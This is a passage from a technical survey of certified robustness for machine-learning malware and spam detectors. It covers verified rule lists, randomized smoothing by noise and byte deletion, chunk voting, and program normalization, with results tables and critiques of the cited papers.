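The small-neighbourhood property uses an L-infinity ball with rescaled features, but it limits the score rather than the verdict. Requiring a constant verdict in the ball around every possible input would be useless, because small steps could connect any vector to any other and the classifier would have to give them all the same label. Local robustness avoids this problem only because researchers check it at selected inputs.

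Unlike monotonicity, the high-confidence property lets low-cost evidence that a program is benign decide a doubtful case, but not reverse a high-confidence detection. Chen and colleagues set the confidence threshold δ to 0.98, which corresponds to a score of about 3.9 under the usual logistic function. The property therefore holds if low-cost changes can never lower the score by more than 3.9.

Their classifier is a list of rules, each of which adds a number to the score when its conditions hold. Training alternates between adding rules to improve accuracy and searching for a pair of inputs that violates a required property. When the search finds such a pair, the procedure adds a constraint that rules out the violation and retrains the classifier, repeating until no violation remains. The search uses integer linear programming, which is exact, so finding no violation proves that the properties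 hold. The procedure can fail to find a classifier, but any classifier it returns has the required properties.

For example, one classifier detects websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. The search might find that a site with three background processes scores lower than an otherwise identical site with one. The new constraint requires the site with three to score at least as high as the site with one.

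The main tests covered these websites, Twitter spam accounts and links in Twitter spam. For spam accounts, the researchers based some properties on market prices. They studied 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts and found that prices rose with the number of followers, so they required that the score never rise as an account gains followers. An attacker can lower the score by gaining followers but has to pay for them. The table shows the results for spam accounts.

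| Classifier | Spam accounts caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosted trees | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 86.7% | 2.7% |
| Rules with monotonicity | 83.2% | 3.2% |
| Rules with stability | 86.0% | 2.1% |
| Rules with high confidence | 86.1% | 2.6% |
| Rules with redundancy | 85.5% | 3.2% |
| Rules with small neighbourhood | 83.9% | 2.5% |
| Rules with all five properties | 81.6% | 2.4% |

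Monotonicity barely reduced the boosted trees' performance here, partly because it applied to only 6 of the 15 features. The classifier could still use the other nine as evidence in either direction, so an attacker could still change them to lower the score. The high-confidence property covered changes to only one low-cost feature at a time, so an attacker who changed several might still overturn a confident verdict.

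For links in Twitter spam, the high-confidence classifier caught 97.6% of malicious links with 5.4% false alarms. Boosted trees that used only features that are hard to fake caught 79.9%, so a defender can lose a lot of useful evidence by discarding every feature that is easy to fake. Chen and colleagues also trained neural networks on local versions of the properties. On this dataset, they found that every network violated the corresponding global property.

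None of the datasets contained program files, and none had more than 25 features, compared with 2,381 in EMBER. Even so, the spam-link classifiers took a median of three days to train, while ordinary boosted trees took a minute.

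## Certificates from random noise and deletion

Monotonic detectors and verified rule lists get their guarantees by restricting the classifier, which usually lowers accuracy. Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, however large. It makes many randomly altered copies of an input, classifies each copy and takes the majority vote. A slightly changed input produces almost the same collection of copies, so the change will not overturn a large enough majority.

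The type of random alteration determines what the certificate covers. Adding noise to numeric features certifies a ball around the feature vector, while randomly deleting bytes certifies all files within a certain edit distance of the original.

### How noise produces a certificate

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the standard result, which applies to any base classifier f. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often to copies of the input x with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every entry.

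Suppose f labels a noisy copy malicious with probability at least p, where p is above 1/2. Then g returns malicious for every vector whose L2 distance from x is less than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, which converts a probability p into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 at p = 0.5, about 1 at p = 0.84 and about 2 at p = 0.977.

The proof is a worst-case argument over f. Changing x by δ shifts all its noisy copies by δ. Among classifiers that label the original copies malicious with probability p, the one whose probability drops most under this shift has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than R. Because f could be this classifier, p alone isn't enough to certify a larger ball.

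Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the certifier classifies a sample of copies and uses a lower confidence bound on p. The certificate then holds with a stated confidence, and it applies to g, not to f.

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the copies harder to classify. On a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 with a smoothed classifier whose ordinary accuracy was 67%. At a radius of 3, they certified 12% with a classifier whose ordinary accuracy was 44%.

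An L2 certificate also implies an L-infinity certificate. If each of n entries moves by at most ε, the L2 distance is at most ε√n, so an L2 radius of R covers the L-infinity ball with ε just under R/√n. For EMBER's 2,381-entry feature vectors, an L2 radius of 1 covers an ε of only about 0.02.

### Deleting bytes

Gaussian noise suits bytes badly, since it produces fractional values and leaves the length of the file unchanged. RS-Del, the method of Huang and colleagues, deletes bytes instead:

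1. Make 1,000 copies of the file, deleting each byte with probability p_del and closing the gaps.
2. Classify the copies and take the majority label.
3. Classify another 4,000 copies and calculate μ, a lower bound (with 95% confidence) on the probability that a copy gets this label.
4. Abstain if μ is below a threshold ν, and otherwise calculate the certified radius.

When the two labels have equal thresholds, ν is 1/2. The radius, rounded down to a whole number, is

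r = log(1 + ν − μ) / log(p_del).

The smoothed detector gives the same label to every byte sequence that r or fewer insertions, deletions and substitutions can produce from the file.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose an attacker substitutes r bytes. With probability p_del^r, the random deletion removes all r of them, and the copy is then one that the original file could equally have produced. The remaining copies, a share of 1 − p_del^r, might all have voted malicious before the change and benign after it. The malicious share after the change is therefore at least

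μ − (1 − p_del^r).

The verdict holds as long as this is at least ν, and solving for r gives the formula. Huang and colleagues show that substitutions are the worst case, so the same radius covers any mixture of edits. Deletion protects against insertion because it can also remove the inserted bytes.

For example, if p_del is 0.995 and μ is 0.98, the radius is log(0.52)/log(0.995), or 130 bytes. Even a unanimous vote (μ = 1) gives only 138 bytes, the largest number that random deletion removes all at once at least half the time.

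Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del with MalConv as the base classifier, trained on files with bytes deleted in the same way. The table gives results on 13,904 Windows files, about half of them malicious.

| Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certified radius | Radius as share of file (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary MalConv) | 98.9% | – | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 0.002% |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 bytes | 0.009% |
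| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 0.026% |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 0.056% |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 0.227% |

With a deletion rate of 99.5%, RS-Del had a certified accuracy of 91% at a radius of 128 bytes. Testing every sequence within that radius would take more than 10³⁰⁸ classifications, whereas RS-Del used 5,000 per file.

Certification still takes a lot of computation for a scanner. Huang and colleagues had not optimised their code, but with 95% deletion, certifying the whole test set took 65 hours of computing, or about 17 seconds per file, compared with five minutes in total for ordinary MalConv.

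Surprisingly, the detector still works when it sees only one byte in 200. Huang and colleagues suggest that some evidence either survives deletion, as byte frequencies do, or occurs in several places. However, added content can dilute byte frequencies.

### 128 bytes in a typical file

The median radius of 137 bytes was 0.056% of the file, which implies a typical file size of about 250,000 bytes. In a file of that size, the 128-byte certificate covers changes to about one byte in 2,000. In a second collection, where files were roughly half a megabyte, 99% deletion gave a median radius of 68 bytes and reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

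Huang and colleagues ran a commercial set of YARA rules, which flag files containing specified patterns, and found that 83% of the matches were each triggered by fewer than 128 bytes. Editing those bytes would defeat most of the rules. This finding applies to pattern-matching rules, and attacks on neural networks often change far more bytes. The 128-byte radius exceeded the median edit distance of two published attacks that alter file headers, but the median for other published attacks ranged from tens of kilobytes to several megabytes.

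A detector can also resist attacks that its certificate doesn't cover, though this protection is unproven. Huang and colleagues ran six published attacks with no limit on the number of edits, and four of them succeeded least often against RS-Del.

One way to enlarge the certificate without deleting more is to lower the share of votes needed for a malicious verdict. If 5% of the votes were enough to flag a file, a unanimous vote would certify 597 bytes instead of 138. The base classifier then needs a higher threshold for voting malicious, to avoid extra false alarms. By adjusting both thresholds, Huang and colleagues raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes at about the same accuracy. Benign files get smaller certificates, which is a sensible trade when the concern is evasion.

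Deleting whole machine instructions instead of single bytes gave the same median radius, 137. Each unit was now an instruction, which can be several bytes long, so the certificate covered larger changes.

The deletion rate can also depend on the length of the file. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) gives a certificate for this case. It needs a new proof because an insertion changes the length and therefore the deletion rate, so the original and changed files no longer produce their shared copies in fixed proportion. On four language tasks, the method increased the median number of sequences covered by up to 30 orders of magnitude. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, only seven more substitutions would be enough to account for that increase. The paper did not test the method on malware, where file lengths vary a great deal.

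### Votes from separate parts of a file

Another approach splits the file into consecutive chunks, classifies each one separately and takes a majority vote. A contiguous edit can overlap only a limited number of chunks, so it can change at most that many votes. Because the chunks are fixed instead of random, the vote count is exact and the certificate needs no confidence level.

Suppose a file has 12 chunks of 512 bytes, with 10 votes for malicious and 2 for benign. An attacker overwrites 1,536 consecutive bytes, which is the length of three chunks but can touch four if the run starts in the middle of one. If all four votes switch to benign, the result is a 6 to 6 tie, which counts as malicious. A run a few bytes longer can touch five chunks, and if all five votes switch, the file is classified as benign by 7 votes to 5.

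In general, a run of p bytes touches at most

Δ = ⌈p/z⌉ + 1

chunks of z bytes, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Each switched vote reduces the malicious lead by two, so a malicious verdict is certified if

malicious votes ≥ benign votes + 2Δ.

*DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied this rule to MalConv, dividing a two-megabyte input into 4 to 24 chunks. The table gives certified accuracy for Δ = 2, which allows a change up to one chunk long.

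| Chunks | Approximate chunk size | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 KB | 98.2% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 256 KB | 97.8% | 40.9% |
| 16 | 128 KB | 93.3% | 49.2% |
| 24 | 85 KB | 90.2% | 54.0% |

Ordinary MalConv scored 98.6%. The figures in the certified column are for changes of different lengths, so they rise partly because smaller chunks limit the attack to a shorter change. The certified changes are much longer than RS-Del's 128 bytes, but about half the files or more get no certificate, probably in large part because of file size. DRSM ignores the padding that fills out short files, so with 256-kilobyte chunks a 250-kilobyte program has only one vote, which is short of the four-vote lead that Δ = 2 requires.

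Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) used much smaller chunks, from 512 to 4,096 bytes, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*. Smaller chunks help small files most. With 4,096-byte chunks, a 10,000-byte program has three votes, and a short edit that crosses a chunk boundary can change two of them.

They also dealt with insertion, which Saha and colleagues had listed among the changes DRSM covers. Inserting bytes in the middle of a file shifts all later bytes, so it can alter every later chunk and invalidate DRSM's count. Gibert and colleagues therefore pad the header and each section of the program with zeros to a whole number of chunks before classifying it, so that new content in one section leaves the chunks of the others intact.

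Inserted chunks add benign votes without removing malicious ones, so Gibert and colleagues require a lead of only Δ for insertions. In the 12-chunk example, the lead of 8 certifies insertions of up to seven chunks. If the new content occupies its own chunks, the worst result is 10 votes to 9, and the file is still classified as malicious.

But this rule can require one vote too few. If the new content starts in the padded end of an existing chunk, it can switch that chunk's vote and add seven benign ones, for a result of 9 to 10. A lead of Δ + 1 would cover this case. The correction would probably change the published figures little, because one vote seldom matters in a file with hundreds of chunks.

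Those figures come from Windows programs of up to one megabyte in the BODMAS collection. The table gives the certified accuracy of MalConv with 512-byte chunks, whose ordinary accuracy was 96.1%.

| Size of change, as share of file | Overwriting one block | Inserting one block |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 88.2% | 93.7% |
| 30% | 80.5% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
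| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 100% | – | 0% |

The zeros follow from majority voting. Overwriting half the file can switch half the votes plus one, and inserting as much content as the file already holds can add as many votes as there were originally. Gibert and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and detection fell sharply in their tests when they inserted benign content at least as large as the original program.

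### Coverage of the byte-level certificates

RS-Del counts edited bytes wherever they are, while the chunk methods count the blocks they fall in.

| Method | Changes covered | Changes outside the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| RS-Del | Any insertions, deletions and substitutions, up to a small total | A larger total, even if the added content does nothing |
| DRSM | One overwritten block, or content added at the end | Edits scattered through the file, and insertions that shift later content |
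| Chunks with padding | Overwritten or inserted blocks, each with its own allowance | Many scattered edits, and additions as large as the file |

Gibert and colleagues' rule for several blocks adds a separate Δ for each, so it allows two chunks for even a tiny edit. An attack that rewrites instructions throughout a program can exceed what the vote can tolerate while changing few bytes. DRSM still resisted some attacks of this type. One that moves code around the file succeeded on 89.5% of malware against ordinary MalConv and on 1% to 42% against the versions of DRSM. Saha and colleagues did not test an attack that deliberately alters every chunk, though they consider one difficult but feasible.

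Gibert and colleagues also compared the defences against an attack that combined several ways of adding content. With MalConv as the base classifier, chunk voting detected 85.2% of the altered malware, RS-Del 66.0% and the unprotected network 33.0%. But with MalConvGCT, a newer version of MalConv, chunk voting detected 83.0%, only two points more than no defence.

The comparison with RS-Del may also be unfair. Gibert and colleagues write that they followed the original paper in removing each byte with probability 3%, but in that paper Huang and colleagues deleted between 90% and 99.9% of bytes. At 3%, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of log(0.5)/log(0.03), or about 0.2, which rounds down to zero. Unless the 3% refers to the bytes kept, the test used a version of RS-Del that can't certify robustness to even a one-byte change.

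### Noise on EMBER features

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026), by Giri and colleagues, returns to feature space. Its smoothed classifier makes 50 copies of a file's 2,381-entry EMBER vector. In each copy it sets 20% of the feature groups to zero, then adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 to 10% of the features in the other groups. An ensemble of decision trees classifies the copies. From the vote, Giri and colleagues calculate a lower bound p_lower with 99.9% confidence and certify an L2 ball of radius

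R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_lower).

The largest radius these settings allow is small. For a unanimous vote of N copies, their confidence bound (the Wilson score bound) simplifies to N/(N + z²), where z is about 3.09 for one-sided 99.9% confidence. With N = 50 this is 50/59.5, or 0.84, and

R = 0.3 × Φ⁻¹(0.84) ≈ 0.30.

The two-sided value of z gives 0.28. More copies would help, since a unanimous vote of 4,000 would give about 0.85.

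If the features keep EMBER's raw units, a radius of 0.30 excludes almost every edit to a program. Importing one more function raises the import count by 1 and moves the vector outside the ball. The corresponding L-infinity ball has an ε of about 0.006.

A more basic problem is that Cohen and colleagues' theorem requires noise on every feature in every copy. Here, a given feature is zero in 20% of copies, noisy in 8% and unchanged in the other 72%.

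The certificate can be false when the base classifier uses thresholds, as decision trees do. For example, a hypothetical classifier labels a file benign if one feature exceeds a positive threshold t, and malicious otherwise. If a malicious file's value is just below t, the unchanged copies, the zeroed copies and half of the noisy ones vote malicious, for a total of 96%. With 48 votes out of 50, the formula gives a radius of about 0.23. But if the feature rises just past t, all the unchanged copies switch, and 76% of the votes are then benign. This increase can be arbitrarily small, so it can fall within the certified radius.

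*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) derives a valid certificate for noise on a random subset of an input's parts, such as some of an image's pixels. The certificate needed its own proof because the original and changed inputs can produce the same noisy copy only if the random selection includes every changed part. By this reasoning, nothing can be certified at Giri and colleagues' settings. The noise or blanking reaches a changed feature in only 28% of copies. Without further knowledge of the base classifier, its votes on the other 72% might all switch, so even a unanimous vote can't guarantee a majority after one feature changes.

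Another difficulty is that Giri and colleagues search for each file's largest certifiable noise scale, while Cohen and colleagues' theorem uses the same σ for every input. The largest noise scale also need not give the largest radius, because p_lower can be barely above 0.5 at that scale, which puts Φ⁻¹(p_lower) close to zero.

The smoothed classifier could be harder to evade in practice even without a valid certificate. Giri and colleagues tested this with a tool that rewrites a program's instructions without changing what the program does. The table shows the share of rewritten malware that each classifier detected.

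| Noise added to the features after rewriting | Unprotected classifier | Smoothed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.80% | 99.86% |
| 10% | 94.77% | 99.86% |
| 20% | 91.92% | 99.78% |
| 40% | 84.14% | 99.60% |

Rewriting the programs did not lower the unprotected classifier's detection rate, which was 99.77% on the original malware. On the rewritten programs, the smoothed classifier did better by 0.06 percentage points, or about three files in 5,000. Its advantage was larger only when the researchers added synthetic noise to the feature vectors, which then need not match any program. The smoothed classifier had also trained on noise of the same general type.

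Giri and colleagues nevertheless conclude that rewriting significantly degrades the unprotected classifier. Their test appears weak, since they measured most rewritten files as over 99% similar to the originals in feature space.

A second experiment, with MalConv, gives no evidence about evasion either. When the researchers corrupted 40% of the bytes, the unprotected network's accuracy fell to 65.5%, but it still detected every malicious file, so all its errors were false alarms.

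### What edit distance gains and where size still matters

Edit distance measures changes to the file itself, so it avoids the earlier problems with fractional values, shifted bytes and rescaled features. However, many of the byte sequences it covers would not run. A defender can compute the edit distance between a program and its altered version to check whether the certificate applies.

The size limit remains because the copies of the original and changed files left after random deletion must overlap enough to preserve the vote. Under RS-Del's formula, even a unanimous vote certifies a change of r bytes only if random deletion removes all r bytes at least half the time. For large r, the chance of keeping any one byte is therefore at most about 0.69/r. If r is a share s of the file, the base classifier receives at most about 0.69/s bytes on average, whatever the file's length. Certifying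 changes to 1% of a file leaves it about 69 bytes, and certifying 10% leaves about 7. Lowering the malicious threshold to 5% of votes makes these numbers about four times as large, which is still too few bytes to recognise most programs.

Chunk voting certifies much larger blocks because each vote depends on a single continuous part of the file. But it decides by majority, so adding benign content to a file weakens the malicious vote by lowering the share of malicious chunks, just as the high-entropy share fell in the three-feature detector. An attacker who can double a program's size can add enough benign chunks to outvote all the original ones. A monotonic detector avoids this problem if added content cannot lower its features.

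## Giving programs with the same behaviour the same verdict

A definition of robustness that limits the size of a change excludes large edits, and a monotonic score protects only against changes that add content. Someone hiding malware can also replace parts of a program with equivalents, which may alter thousands of bytes and lower some feature values while raising others. A definition that doesn't use distance covers such edits by requiring a detector to give the same verdict to all programs linked by behaviour-preserving transformations.

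### Roots in program analysis

In 2007, Dalla Preda, Christodorescu and colleagues, in *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection*, judged detectors by how they treat rewritten copies of known malware. An obfuscation is a transformation that makes a program harder to analyse but preserves what it does. For a given class of obfuscations, they defined two properties:

- **Completeness:** the detector catches every program that contains a copy of the malware rewritten by an obfuscation in the class.
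- **Soundness:** the detector flags a program only if it contains such a copy.

To prove these properties, they describe a program by its traces. A trace lists the states the program passes through as it runs, and each state consists of the next command and the contents of memory. Their model detector ignores the commands and compares only the memory contents. If malware sets a variable to 1, then 2, then 6, its trace without the commands is 1, 2, 6. Inserting commands that have no effect might turn this into 1, 1, 2, 6, 6, but a detector that drops repeated states still gets 1, 2, 6.

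In general, the detector applies a function α that discards some details of each trace. If an obfuscation never changes what α keeps, the detector is complete for that obfuscation. If α discards everything, the detector is complete for every obfuscation, but it also flags every program. Discarding more detail makes a detector harder to fool but causes more false alarms.

A detector can be both sound and complete for all conservative obfuscations, a broad class that keeps the states of each original trace in the same order but may add other states between them. For example, an obfuscation can shuffle the code in a file and add jumps that keep the order of execution. The detector achieves both properties by searching for the states of the malware's trace in order, allowing other states in between.

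Dalla Preda and colleagues also analysed existing detectors. Signature scanning, which looks for known sequences of instructions, is generally sound but not complete. *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection*, by Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues (2005), presents a detector that takes into account what instructions do, and Dalla Preda and colleagues proved that this detector is complete for several common obfuscations.

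These proofs assume that supporting tools work perfectly. One such tool recovers a program's possible execution paths from its file, which is often difficult in practice. Dalla Preda and colleagues also note that every detector can be defeated by some obfuscation, because malware detection is undecidable. Such a guarantee therefore covers only a stated class of changes.

### Early malware normalization

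A defender can also keep an ordinary detector and rewrite each program into a standard form before scanning it. *Malware normalization* (Christodorescu, Kinder and colleagues, 2005) describes a normalizer that does this. A later paper, *Software Transformations to Improve Malware Detection* (Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues), tests one that reverses packing, code reordering and the insertion of code with no effect.

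They made hundreds of variants of ten viruses and ran four commercial scanners on them. The table gives the share of variants each scanner detected when the obfuscation covered 90% of the program.

| Scanner | Reordered code | Inserted code | Either, after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee | 40.7% | 25% | 100% |
| Sophos | 10% | 7.5% | 100% |
| Norton | 67% | 69% | 100% |
| ClamAV | 75.5% | 76.5% | 100% |

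The researchers made these variants with the same kinds of rewriting that the normalizer reverses, so the 100% detection rate is not evidence about other kinds of rewriting. Normalization also improved detection of 90 variants made with seven existing packing tools, though not to 100%. Some scanners' signatures depended on where the program starts running, which the normalizer did not always restore.

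A normalizer does not have to recover the original program, as long as it gives every variant the same form and the scanner's signatures come from normalized samples. Suppose the original adds 1 to a number, and a variant adds 1, subtracts 1, adds 2 and subtracts 1. Removing the variant's first two steps leaves "add 2, subtract 1", while removing its last three leaves "add 1". Both results are correct because each still adds 1 overall.

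In *Normalizing Metamorphic Malware Using Term Rewriting*, Walenstein, Mathur and colleagues (2006) studied malware that rewrites itself using a fixed list of substitutions. They examined when a normalizer can be perfect, meaning that it reduces all variants of a piece of malware to one form that no other program reaches. A normalizer can apply the substitutions in reverse, but the process must always end, and the result must not depend on the order of the steps.

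The second requirement is harder to meet. For example, the rules ab → c and bc → a can turn the string abc into cc or aa, neither of which can be rewritten further. Adding the rule cc → aa fixes this case, but ccc can then become aac or caa, so another rule is needed. A standard procedure adds such rules automatically, but it may never finish.

Walenstein and colleagues tested the approach on a virus that, by their conservative estimate, can produce at least 10⁶⁸⁶ different second-generation copies. After they added the missing rules by hand, their normalizer reduced all 26 test variants to the same 2,166 lines. Without them, the results were still more than 98% identical to the normalized original. Both versions of the normalizer skipped some checks on when a rule may apply, and each applied rules wrongly in two or three places, so the output did not always behave like the input.

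### The relational adversary

*Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2020) brought normalization to machine-learning classifiers. A later version, *Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2022), added experiments on malware.

Both describe the attacker by a relation R, a set of pairs (x, z) in which the attacker can turn x into z in one step. The notation x →* z means that some number of steps, possibly none, leads from x to z. A relational adversary can use any such z, and a classifier f is robust at x if

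f(z) = f(x) for every z with x →* z.

This is local robustness with the ε-ball replaced by everything the attacker can reach in any number of steps. f is robust everywhere if no single step in R changes its verdict, because then no chain of steps can change it either.

Two programs belong to the same equivalence class if the attacker can turn each into the other. A normalizer N chooses one member of each class and maps every other member to it. Normalize-and-predict trains the classifier on normalized programs and gives a new program x the verdict f(N(x)). If z is in the same class as x, then N(z) = N(x), so

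f(N(z)) = f(N(x)).

The guarantee holds for any classifier f and for every program, and it needs no verifier.

Normalization can cover many variants at once. If a program calls 20 functions and each has three interchangeable versions, the attacker can choose among 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. A normalizer that always picks the same version of each function reduces them all to one. Adversarial training would have to search for the worst combination. Wang and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-hard in general, which researchers believe makes it harder than NP-hard problems such as verifying an epsilon-ball.

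Some changes can't be reversed, for example when an attacker can add code but not remove it. The 2020 version merges all programs connected by changes in either direction, which guarantees robustness but can lower accuracy more than necessary. Suppose one program makes up 2% of files, and an attacker can turn it into a malicious program or a benign one, each of which makes up 49%. The attacker can't reverse either change. Merging all three programs gives them the same label, so the classifier is correct on only about half of files. A classifier that labels the two common programs correctly is robust on both, so its robust accuracy is 98%.

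The 2022 version therefore merges only programs that can be turned into each other and uses adversarial training against one-way changes. Gimenez and colleagues' definition instead avoids the difficulty by forbidding only changes from a malicious verdict to a benign one, so a detector that labels the rare program benign can label both common ones correctly. The definitions agree on two-way changes, because if neither direction can turn a malicious verdict benign, both programs must have the same verdict.

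### A class that contains both labels

Programs with the same behaviour can still deserve different labels. Remote-control software is legitimate when a company installs it to support its staff and malicious when a criminal installs it secretly. In an invented example, programs A, B and C are three forms of the same remote-control software, and D is a calculator. Reordering code converts between A and B, and swapping a function for an equivalent converts between B and C. A and C are connected only through B, but that is enough to put all three in one class.

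| Program | Share of files | Correct label | Plain classifier | Normalized classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | malicious | malicious | malicious |
| B | 10% | malicious | malicious | malicious |
| C | 20% | benign | benign | malicious |
| D | 40% | benign | benign | benign |

The plain classifier is right about every unaltered file. But an attacker can turn A or B into C, so the classifier can miss all the malware. By Wang and colleagues' definition, it is also not robust at C, because C can be turned into A. Only D counts toward the classifier's robust accuracy, which is 40%.

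The normalized classifier has to give A, B and C the same label. Malicious is the better choice, since it is correct for 40% of files, while benign is correct for only 20%. With that choice, the classifier's accuracy is 80% with or without an attack. No classifier has a higher robust accuracy here, because one that gives A, B and C different labels is not robust at any of the three.

Wang and colleagues prove this in general. Any program that can be turned into one member of a class can also be turned into every other member. If a classifier gives two members different labels, it is therefore not robust at any program that can be turned into them. Giving the two members the same label cannot lower robust accuracy. It can lower ordinary accuracy, but only on programs that an attacker could already have modified to be misclassified.

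Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many attackers alter their files. If a share q of the malware evades the plain classifier, the classifier's accuracy is 100% − 40% × q, which falls below 80% once q exceeds one half. The most accurate label for the class also depends on the mix of files. If C were more common than A and B together, that label would be benign, and the detector would miss all the malware in the class even without an attack.

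### Results on source code

Wang and colleagues' main experiment used a classifier that predicts which programmer wrote a piece of source code. The attacker rewrites the code so that the classifier attributes it to someone else. The experiment used 1,632 C++ files by 204 programmers and a published attack with 42 kinds of rewriting, such as replacing one type of loop with another.

The normalizer covers 35 of the 42. It counts 16 features of the code, such as the number of "for" loops, and applies only rewritings that lower the total. Each rewriting lowers the total by at least 1, so the process must end. It is fast, but it may stop before reaching the exact standard form.

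The table shows the accuracy of one kind of neural network trained in three ways. The last row comes from the 2022 version.

| Test files | Plain | Adversarial training | Normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.4% | 76.7% | 78.7% |
| Altered with the 35 covered rewritings | 21.1% | 30.8% | 73.7% |
| Altered with all 42 | 0.9% | 25.1% | 71.5% |
| Altered with all 42, planned around the normalizer | 0.9% | 25.2% | 49.9% |

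Against all 42 rewritings, normalization was 70.6 percentage points better than the plain network and 46.4 points better than adversarial training. A perfect normalizer would have kept accuracy at 78.7% against the 35 covered rewritings, so the shortcut lowered accuracy by five points.

The last row is the fairer test, because a defender should expect attackers to learn about the normalizer. In this test, the attack had more success with the seven rewritings the normalizer does not cover, and accuracy fell to 49.9%, still about twice the accuracy after adversarial training.

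Ordinary training took less than 12 hours, and normalizing the files added less than 12 hours. Adversarial training added more than 20 days, even though Wang and colleagues saved time by training against a weakened attack. The resulting network was about 60% accurate against the weakened attack but only 25.1% accurate against the full one. A defender with more computing power might narrow the gap.

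In the same experiment, the full attack's behaviour-preserving changes moved the plain network's feature vectors by an average L2 distance equal to 61.4% of the original vector's length. After normalization, the average was 14.3%. The normalizer brings most of the altered programs back towards the original rather than certifying a ball large enough to contain them.

### Results on malware features

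The 2022 version also uses 19,000 malicious and 19,000 benign Windows programs to test a detector that records which of 22,761 system functions a program calls. The modelled attacker can add calls and replace functions with equivalents. Wang and colleagues identified nearly 2,000 groups of equivalent functions and merged each group into one entry, which is 1 if the program calls any function in the group, so replacing a function with another from its group leaves the vector unchanged. Their detector combines this normalization with adversarial training against added calls.

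| Detector | Malware missed, unaltered | Malware missed, under attack | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6.2% | 100% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial training on additions | 6.4% | 89.9% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training on additions and replacements | 5.8% | 27.9% | 12.1% |
| Normalization and adversarial training | 5.0% | 5.5% | 11.9% |

The second detector was trained against added calls but not replaced functions, and attackers who could do both evaded it almost nine times out of ten. Most evasions of the third detector came from an attack that was too slow to use in training. Normalization made that attack's search over replacements pointless, because no replacement then changes the vector.

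These attacks changed feature vectors, and the researchers did not build working programs from the changed vectors. The researchers found the groups by matching names, for example where several libraries contain the same function, but matching names do not prove that the functions are interchangeable in every program. All four detectors raised far too many false alarms for practical use.

The 5.5% is only partly backed by a guarantee, because adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness to added calls. A monotonic classifier on the merged entries would. Replacing a function leaves each entry unchanged and adding a call can only raise it, so neither could lower the score. This resembles how ERDALT can add up the counts of interchangeable functions. Wang and colleagues did not test this combination, which would probably reduce accuracy somewhat.

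### Limits of normalization

No normalizer can work perfectly for all programs. One that gave two programs the same form exactly when they behaved the same would let us decide whether any two programs are equivalent, which is undecidable. Practical normalizers therefore cover a list of transformations that someone has to write. Walenstein and colleagues worked out their virus's substitutions by reading its code and sometimes following it in a debugger. They argue that this effort is tolerable because the engines that rewrite malware change slowly and malware authors reuse them. Unknown engines remain a problem because their transformations may not be on the list.

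General-purpose methods need less preparation but offer weaker guarantees. In *Using Code Normalization for Fighting Self-Mutating Malware*, Bruschi, Martignoni and Monga normalized programs with techniques that compilers use to simplify code. Walenstein and colleagues point out that two equivalent programs may still differ after normalization.

If the list leaves out a transformation, variants of the same malware can get different forms, and one may evade detection. If it wrongly treats two different programs as equivalent, every program in the merged class still gets the same verdict, but the detector can no longer tell those two programs apart. The same trade-off appeared with α in Dalla Preda and colleagues' work.

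The normalizer's analysis can also fail. Christodorescu and colleagues acknowledge that their system may not restore a program if it cannot recover the instructions and the order in which they run. Their prototype took about 10 to 20 seconds to undo packing or reordering, and much longer to remove code with no effect because it had to check every candidate section. Rebuilding the program sometimes needed manual help. A scanner that handles millions of files would need a faster, fully automatic version.

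Normalization also removes evidence. Accuracy on unaltered source code fell by 9.7 percentage points for the neural network and by 14.3 for a random forest. Authorship is especially difficult because the classifier relies on habits of style that rewriting can change. Wang and colleagues' normalizer does not rename variables and functions, partly because renaming could hide the true author. In malware detection, packing can itself be a warning sign, as in Incer and colleagues' features. A normalizer that unpacks every file discards that sign unless the detector records it separately.

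### Features that record behaviour

A feature mapping can do part of what a normalizer does. If φ records what a program does when it runs, many programs with different bytes have the same vector, so any classifier that uses φ must give them the same verdict. For example, packing a file may not change its sandbox report.

The guarantee covers only programs with identical records, and behaviour-preserving changes can alter the record, as in Tsingenopoulos and colleagues' attacks on sandbox reports. A record also covers only observed runs. Christodorescu and colleagues could rely on a single run to unpack a program because the unpacking routine must produce the same code every time, but the rest of the program may behave differently with other inputs or outside the test environment. Walenstein and colleagues add that scanning behaviour in an emulator is resource-intensive and that malware authors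 know ways to defeat it.

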